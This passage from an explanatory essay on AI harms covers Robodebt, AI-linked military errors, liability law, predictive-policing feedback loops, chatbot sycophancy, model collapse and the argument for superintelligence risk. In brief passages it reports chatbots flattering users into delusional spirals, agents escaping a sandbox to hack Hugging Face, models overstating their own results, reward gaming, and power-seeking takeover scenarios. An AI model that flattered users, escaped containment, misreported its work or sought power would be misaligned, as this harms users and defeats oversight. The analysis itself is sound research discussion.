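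- The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 claimed that no new legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask what had changed, a finding he rejects. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department operating the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet.
- In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, repeatedly warned her superiors that the debts were wrong. They did not act on her warnings.
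- The same year the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated, and the departments misled him about the legal advice.
- Also in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped.
- In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for the final version.

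The government gave up the scheme in November 2019, facing a Federal Court case it expected to lose. The court later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but the government dismissed none of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million of taxpayers' money.

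This is a clear case of many hands, but there was no responsibility gap, because anyone could check the calculation on paper and lawyers had predicted the problem before the first letter went out. Officials lost track of responsibility by leaving warnings in draft, omitting them from briefings and not answering them, none of which the computer made them do.

One way to decide whether Robodebt was an AI harm is to imagine a clerk applying the same policy by hand. The clerk would have produced the same false debts by dividing annual income by 26, so the error came from the institution. But no clerk could have started thousands of cases a week, so much of the scale came from automation. Machine learning played no part. Robodebt still supports the present-harm view, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

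Whether a system counts as AI affects how it is regulated. The European Union's AI Act leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a European version of Robodebt, even though such a system can ruin people.

### The Chinese ship and the Iranian school

Two military cases from 2026 are harder to judge, because most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officials.

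CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story of the Chinese ship. According to Feng's (2026) summary of the CNN report, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, the analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list. The analyst missed the chatbot's false claim about nuclear components, then used AI again to turn the answer into a formal report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Because it was in the standard format, they could not tell that the analyst had relied on a chatbot.

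Two of CNN's four sources said that armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and two said that planes were in the air, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, and that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Without knowing this, outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor sold the military an unsuitable tool or an analyst used a tool that the military had never approved.

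The sources added that similar errors had happened before, and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching AI mistakes in target identification. If that is true, the institution is more at fault than the analyst. According to Jacobin, CNN partly blamed younger, "AI native" analysts for trusting the technology too much. Blaming them would conveniently protect the institution. The pressure to use AI came from the top. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and an extra check on an intelligence report can easily look like such a barrier.

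In the other case, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that in September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility.

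The military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). One of its main systems was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours.

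The causes of the Minab strike are less certain. In March, according to Military Times, people briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation, citing officials involved in a Pentagon review that the government has not released. The officials blamed outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline goes further than the findings Erfan describes, in which AI is one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that staff had cut hours of work to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven and assuming that it would flag any errors. Maven had recommended the school site as a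 target, according to the same investigation.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, however, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign held humans responsible, not AI. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but this was a belief, not a finding. The Pentagon's own review could settle the matter if it were published.

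Even if Petraeus is right, a human decision may involve little judgment. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds. Many officers shared the work, so each had longer than that, but someone with a few minutes per target can do little more than approve a recommendation. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The school would then be a different kind of failure from the ship, because Maven may only have passed on an old record that nobody had corrected, whereas the chatbot produced a falsehood.

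The military had trouble checking targets before it had this software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and, as The Yeshiva World reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help, since software can compare thousands of old records with new photographs without getting tired. It will also tempt officers to assume, once again, that the software has caught the errors.

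### Saying that a model "went rogue"

In both military cases people argued over whether to blame the machine. Gebru thinks that blaming the machine suits the companies that make it, which was her point in asking whether a bridge can decide to collapse. Saying that a model "went rogue" presents the model as the culprit. But nobody can fine a model, dismiss it or send it to prison, so when the model gets the blame, nobody is held to account. The company that trained and released it then looks like a bystander. The computer scientist Talia Ringer made a similar complaint in a Truthout op-ed on 28 September 2026, under the subheading "We can’t let AI companies launder responsibility for tools they created."

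In 1996 Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability, and at least one company has since done so in a legal dispute. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. When he sought compensation, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

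One reply to Gebru is that engineers study how bridges behave. In November 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind, four months after it opened. A board of engineers found that its designers had followed the accepted practice of the time, but that nobody had properly understood what wind could do to such a light, flexible deck. Designers then began testing models of their bridges in wind tunnels. Engineers could study why the bridge twisted without blaming it, and without that research other bridges might have fallen too. Asking why OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox before they hacked Hugging Face is similar work, and it need not excuse OpenAI.

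A developer can be at fault for the harm an AI system does even when the system is hard to control. English and American courts have long held that someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if they locked the cage carefully, because tigers are dangerous and hard to control. By the same reasoning, a company that releases an AI agent it can't reliably control is more responsible for what the agent does.

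Gebru and Ringer are therefore right about who should answer for a model's conduct, and the Air Canada case shows that companies will blame the system if they can. But their argument is about blame, not about how controllable the systems are, so a person could accept all of it and still agree with Hubinger about the danger.

### What liability law can and cannot repair

The tiger rule is an example of *strict liability*, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. It deals with much of Matthias's responsibility gap because it applies even when nobody could have known or controlled what the machine would do. Nissenbaum recommended it for consumer software in 1996, though she warned that paying for harm is different from answering for it.

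Lawmakers have begun to make it harder to avoid responsibility for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. In the European Union, new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, presume that a product was defective, which should help victims who can't find out how a system works. The risk of paying damages also gives firms a reason to test products before selling them.

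Compensation, however, is a poor remedy for some of these failures. Robodebt's victims won a lot of money, but the officials who ignored the warnings paid none of it. A person who never learns that a program rejected her can't sue for compensation.

These laws largely don't apply to war. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defense system, but in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because they arose from combat. The United States later paid the families US$61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability. The families in Minab would probably face the same obstacle if they sued the Pentagon or Palantir.

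The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets, because it can't pay more than it has. In other industries, governments have dealt with this problem by acting before any accident. Since 1957, for example, the United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, while capping their liability. Compulsory insurance could make AI companies more careful about disasters that people would survive, but no policy could pay out after human extinction.

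## How automated decisions feed on their own results

Courts and insurers can deal with an error only after somebody has found it, and some automated systems distort the records people would use to find it. A crime forecast, for example, changes where police go, and so which crimes they see and record. If the program then learns from those records, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data or behavior from which it later learns.

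Lenders have the same problem. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it turned away would have. If its program wrongly rates everyone in one town as a bad risk, the bank makes no loans there, and no repayments come in to prove the program wrong. (AI that speeds up AI research is a feedback loop too, though of a very different kind.)

### Two districts and an urn

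*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how such a loop affects police patrols. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she sees a crime there, she adds another ball of that color. The model therefore assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, and only crimes that police see enter the record.

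Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime. The share of red balls will settle at a random value, not necessarily half, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to A. The officer learns so little about the district she seldom visits that she can't discover the two are alike.

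Now suppose a patrol sees a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues' goal of patrolling in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of the patrols, but they proved that B's share tends to 100%. B gains more balls per visit, and the extra balls bring it more visits. However many balls each district already has, B's pile grows by a larger percentage than A's, so the split doesn't settle until A gets no patrols.

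This example uses averages instead of random draws because they are easier to follow. A police force divides 1,000 patrols a month between districts A and B in proportion to their total recorded crimes. Each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, so each gets 500 patrols in the first month. The force records 50 crimes in A and 55 in B that month. The totals are now 150 and 155, so B gets 50.8% of the next month's patrols. The table compares this force with one that uses only the previous month's records.

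| Month | B's share of patrols, using all records | B's share, using only last month's records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| 13 | 54.2% | 75.8% |
| 25 | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The proof concerns the infinitely long run, but how quickly patrols shift depends on how long the force keeps its records. The force that keeps every record would need more than a billion years to send 90% of its patrols to B, while the one that keeps records for only a month takes two years, because it has no older records to slow the drift.

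Real programs lie in between. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing each day and used crime figures from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded drug crime had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, so dividing patrols between them in proportion to drug use would have given the first 56.7%. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share climbed toward 100%.

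The effect is much weaker when residents' calls also enter the record, since people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that calls don't remove the distortion, but their formula suggests that what remains can be small. If calls and patrols count equally, the first Oakland district ends up with about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and district B in the example above gets 53.6% instead of 52.4%. This assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to report crime, which is doubtful.

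Their correction discards some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force should discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose 900 patrols in A find 90 crimes and 100 patrols in B find 11. The force keeps 9 crimes from A and, on average, 9.9 from B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Pollsters similarly give less weight to people their survey was more likely to reach. In a year-long simulation of PredPol, then the best-known commercial program for predicting crime, the corrected predictions hovered around the right ratio, though they were still noisy. The correction fails if officers look harder for crime in one district than in the other, because it adjusts for the number of patrols, not for how thoroughly officers search.

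### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study, *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records of drug crime and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm would have repeatedly sent police to the same mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed the extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm picked those places even more often.

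No police force had done this. PredPol did not predict drug crime, and its defenders objected that it used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data included both, and that any such data will overrepresent places where police look harder or residents call more. She also argued that the loop would form even if the estimate of drug use were wrong. She is right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect in a real city depends on which crimes the program predicts.

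*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzes data from real patrols. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with twenty small boxes to patrol. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, and the officers did not know which. The share of arrests that involved Black or Latino people did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

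Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, so they had an interest in the result. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have been biased themselves. A larger problem is that a feedback loop builds up over time, and the algorithm and the analysts drew on the same division's records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted those records, the analysts would have used the distorted records too, and the trial could have missed the effect. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased from one day to the next, but weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

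Despite their dispute with Lum, Brantingham and his co-authors agree with her on some points. Their program used reports of burglary and car crime, which victims usually make, but they wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if a police force instead used data on arrests or on crimes that officers choose whether to pursue.

The Markup (2021) analyzed millions of PredPol's actual predictions and found that the software predicted more crime in neighborhoods with fewer white residents. This pattern could come from a feedback loop, real differences in crime, or differences in who calls the police, and we can't tell which from the predictions alone. Los Angeles dropped the program in 2020, and the company closed at the end of 2023.

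A newer simulation suggests that feedback loops depend on the prediction method and the pattern of reported crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several methods using crime data from Baltimore. Bias did not grow steadily, and it sometimes shrank when the pattern of reported crime changed. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate than the alternatives, but its bias usually grew fastest. Bias grew much more slowly in a method that averaged crime over a long period, which is consistent with the urn with a long memory.

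### People who learn from a biased machine

A feedback loop can also run through people's judgment. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

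The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 judgments, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad, enlarging a three-point bias to fifteen points. To find out why, they trained it on correct labels with a three-point bias added, and its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as sad. A program that can't find a pattern in the faces does best by always giving the more common answer, so noisy data turn a small bias into a large one.

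Then 50 new people did the task. Each gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before working with the program, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. While working with it, they called 56.3% sad in their initial answers, and by the last round the figure was 61.4%. The average shift was 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology. Other participants, who saw people's answers instead of the program's, barely changed. When participants believed that the program was a human, they still picked up its bias, but less strongly.

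Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After 100 participants had seen such pictures for a second and a half each, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

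The same process can also improve people's judgment. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate on their own, by about as much as others became biased when they worked with a biased one. Participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second algorithm on the newly biased people's judgments, so they showed that each half of the loop works, but not that bias keeps growing when the loop repeats. They also left open how long the effect lasts.

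*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop receiving its advice. Participants played doctors who diagnosed a fictitious disease from the colors in tissue samples, which is easy to do unaided. A simulated AI gave good advice except on one type of sample, which it always got wrong. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who had worked with the AI got 24% of these samples wrong after the researchers switched it off, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. The bias lasted at least for the few minutes of the test.

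The figure was 15% in the group warned that AI can make mistakes, compared with 24% in the unwarned group, but the difference was not statistically significant. While the AI was on, the two groups got 32% and 35% wrong, so the warning made almost no difference. These results give little support for using a brief warning to fix over-reliance.

Changing the advice works better. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed 782 people photographs of strangers and asked them to choose words describing the strangers' characters. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their bias, though it was less persuasive. The researchers measured choices only while the advice was on the screen, so the study doesn't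 show whether the reversal would last.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

With a chatbot, the loop can run inside a single conversation. A user suggests that he may have found a flaw in physics. The chatbot, which its makers have trained to please, calls the idea promising and adds detail. Researchers call this habit of agreement *sycophancy*. The user then offers a bolder version, and the chatbot builds on that too, because each reply is based on everything written so far.

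Repeated agreement is persuasive because each round can seem like new evidence. Suppose a chatbot user gives his idea even odds of being right, and an honest expert would be twice as likely to praise it if it were right as if it were wrong. Five rounds of honest praise should raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If the chatbot praises everything, its praise gives him no evidence, but he may not know that.

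*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a user who weighs all evidence perfectly and found that even this user could spiral into false confidence. Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not solve the problem, since it could still choose facts that favored the user's idea. Telling the user about sycophancy helped but did not solve it either. This is a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how often real people spiral, but it suggests that spiraling isn't limited to foolish people.

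Real conversations look much as the model would predict. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or his ideas, and that the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas. The logs came from people who had already spiraled, so they don't show how common the problem is. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) found that about 2.6% of the user discussion it examined concerned delusions, but this doesn't measure the share of users affected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, though many of them might have been ill without ChatGPT.

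Training creates a second feedback loop. Companies use people's ratings to improve their chatbots, and people like being told they are right. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 experiment in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a quarrel but increased their trust in the chatbot and preference for it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later explained that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

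On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, after Florida had sued in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violent attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits also accuse it of "encouraging paranoia" and coaching people to kill themselves. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

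OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states' claims are allegations, and the hard part will be showing that the chatbot made a particular person worse. But the states are right to target the company that trains the chatbot. If sycophancy drives the spiral, break reminders only interrupt it, and that company is the one that can reduce the sycophancy.

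### Models trained on the output of models

As chatbots fill the internet with text, developers who gather training data online collect more and more of earlier models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 how this can degrade later models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. They called this degradation *model collapse*.

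When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human writing. A model that reproduces that rate perfectly and writes 1,000 words still has a 37% chance of never using it. If the word is missing, a new model trained only on those 1,000 words couldn't learn it, and neither could any later model in the chain. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer things, such as minority dialects and unusual diseases.

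Shumailov's team mostly replaced the old data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. In a simple statistical model where each generation learns only from the one before, each generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations have ten times the error of one. If each generation instead learns from the original data plus everything produced since, the errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeding about 1.64 times the error of one generation. Gerstgrasser's team found the same contrast when they trained language and image models.

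Researchers still dispute whether accumulating synthetic data alongside real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions. The share of real data also falls as synthetic data accumulate. In the tests for *ForTIFAI* (2025), it dropped from 100% to 15% over six stages. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that image generators drifted steadily further from reality when only a tenth of each round's data was fresh and real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. It reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse,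 but that a high enough ratio of real data keeps a model stable.

Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Some use it to mean that errors grow without limit, while others mean that a model ends up somewhat worse than it would have been with only real data. Keeping the real data can stop errors from growing without limit and still leave the model somewhat worse. Developers now make synthetic data on purpose and test it before use, for example by running generated code or checking generated proofs. These tests add information the model didn't have, and the best models have kept improving.

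### What keeps a loop from running away

If each trip round the loop multiplies an error by more than one, the error grows until something caps it. If each trip halves the old error but adds one new point, the total settles at two points, which may be tolerable. In the police force with a one-month memory, B's lead grew by a factor of 1.1 every month, which was enough to empty district A of patrols.

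Some deliberate randomness would have stopped it. Suppose this force splits a fifth of its patrols evenly between the districts, whatever the records show, and assigns the rest as before. B's share then levels off at 59% instead of heading for 100%. If the force also learns *only* from the patrols it split evenly, it will on average give B the correct 52.4% of the remaining patrols, though its estimates will be noisier because it has fewer records. A bank can do something similar by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its program would reject. Some won't repay, but the bank will find out how many good customers the program turns away.

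If officers stop people more readily in one district, even random patrols will record more crime there. To measure crime accurately, the force would need data that doesn't depend on police, such as the health survey Lum and Isaac used to estimate drug use, but no such data exists for many crimes.

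## The case that superintelligence is the larger danger

People who hold the superintelligence view worry about a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, and they doubt that anyone could correct the resulting machines. By contrast, a police force whose program learns from its own patrols can go wrong for years, but somebody with independent data can still correct it. Since no superintelligent machine exists yet, people who fear one can't point to its victims and have to rely on an argument with several steps, each of which can fail separately.

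### The argument in five steps

Good supplied the beginning of the argument in 1965, and Bostrom worked out most of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline it goes like this:

1. Developers will build machines that surpass people at nearly every intellectual task.
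2. AI will speed up its own development, so machines may pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people have time to adapt.
3. Training does not reliably give a machine the goals its developers intended.
4. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so a machine with unintended goals would have a reason to seek both.
5. If such a machine took control from people, they could not take it back.

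Bostrom based his claim that machines can surpass people partly on hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles in the same time. This suggests that abilities well above the human level are possible, though it doesn't show when machines will reach them.

The argument can be made without its well-known premise that AI will improve itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version leaves it out. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his six premises before criticizing them. His argument requires that powerful AI agents become possible and profitable, that aligned agents be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, and that some misaligned agents seek power over people and end up disempowering everyone. If AI never sped up AI research, this danger would still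 arrive, but later and with more warning. If training reliably produced the intended goals, the argument would fail however intelligent the agents became.

People could still misuse an obedient machine, even one that isn't superintelligent, to design a weapon such as a lethal virus. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate route to extinction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

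### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Good imagined a machine that had already overtaken its designers. The evidence from 2026 concerns an earlier stage, in which people still run the research and AI helps them do it faster.

The best of this evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, took no payment for the work. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the estimated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a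 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips, holding progress back.

The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic may have scored its older models too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Well-specified tasks are also the kind a computer can grade, unlike much of real research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,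 so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, which is triple what they contributed before.

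Better algorithms require researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress without more experiments takes nine times the labor. Cotra raises that figure slightly because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She roughly guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while the company's staff informally say twelve times.

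The agreement between the figures of ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks. If progress grew with the fourth root of labor, tripling progress would take 81 times the labor, and AI's help could not explain most of the speed-up. People are also bad at judging their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging them.

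Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, because better models would speed up the researchers even more. Extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. METR itself was more cautious about the present in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

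In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. However, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

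Both statements could be true, since AI can help a lot without speeding up the whole process from idea to finished model. But a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in a financial newspaper. An outside assessment like METR's would be better evidence than either statement.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the inventing alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

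The test covered only one technique, and the models might have done better with another. Still, the result is good evidence that AI could not yet run the whole loop without people. It is only weak evidence against METR's finding, because METR measured what people and AI achieve together. Researchers who get ten times as much done can greatly speed up AI development before AI can replace them.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that models' abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

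### How training can produce the wrong goals

A faster route to superintelligence would be good news if developers could choose what the machine would pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't, because developers grow an AI more than they build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can look at the numbers and read off a goal. ("Goal" here means an outcome toward which a system's behavior steers. It needn't involve any feelings.)

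Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Our ancestors survived better if they liked sweet food, because it contained energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Evolution had produced a taste for sweetness rather than for energy itself, and the difference showed only when people had the technology to satisfy the taste directly. A machine trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness during training. Bostrom argues in his *orthogonality thesis* that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If so, greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the machine's goal.

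Small versions of the problem are easy to find. Thorstad describes a simulated agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place with lots of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its designers had rewarded the right thing, but the agent had learned a goal that matched it only in the places where it had trained.

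Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophes. These agents were very simple, whereas a language model has learned what people mean by their instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering.

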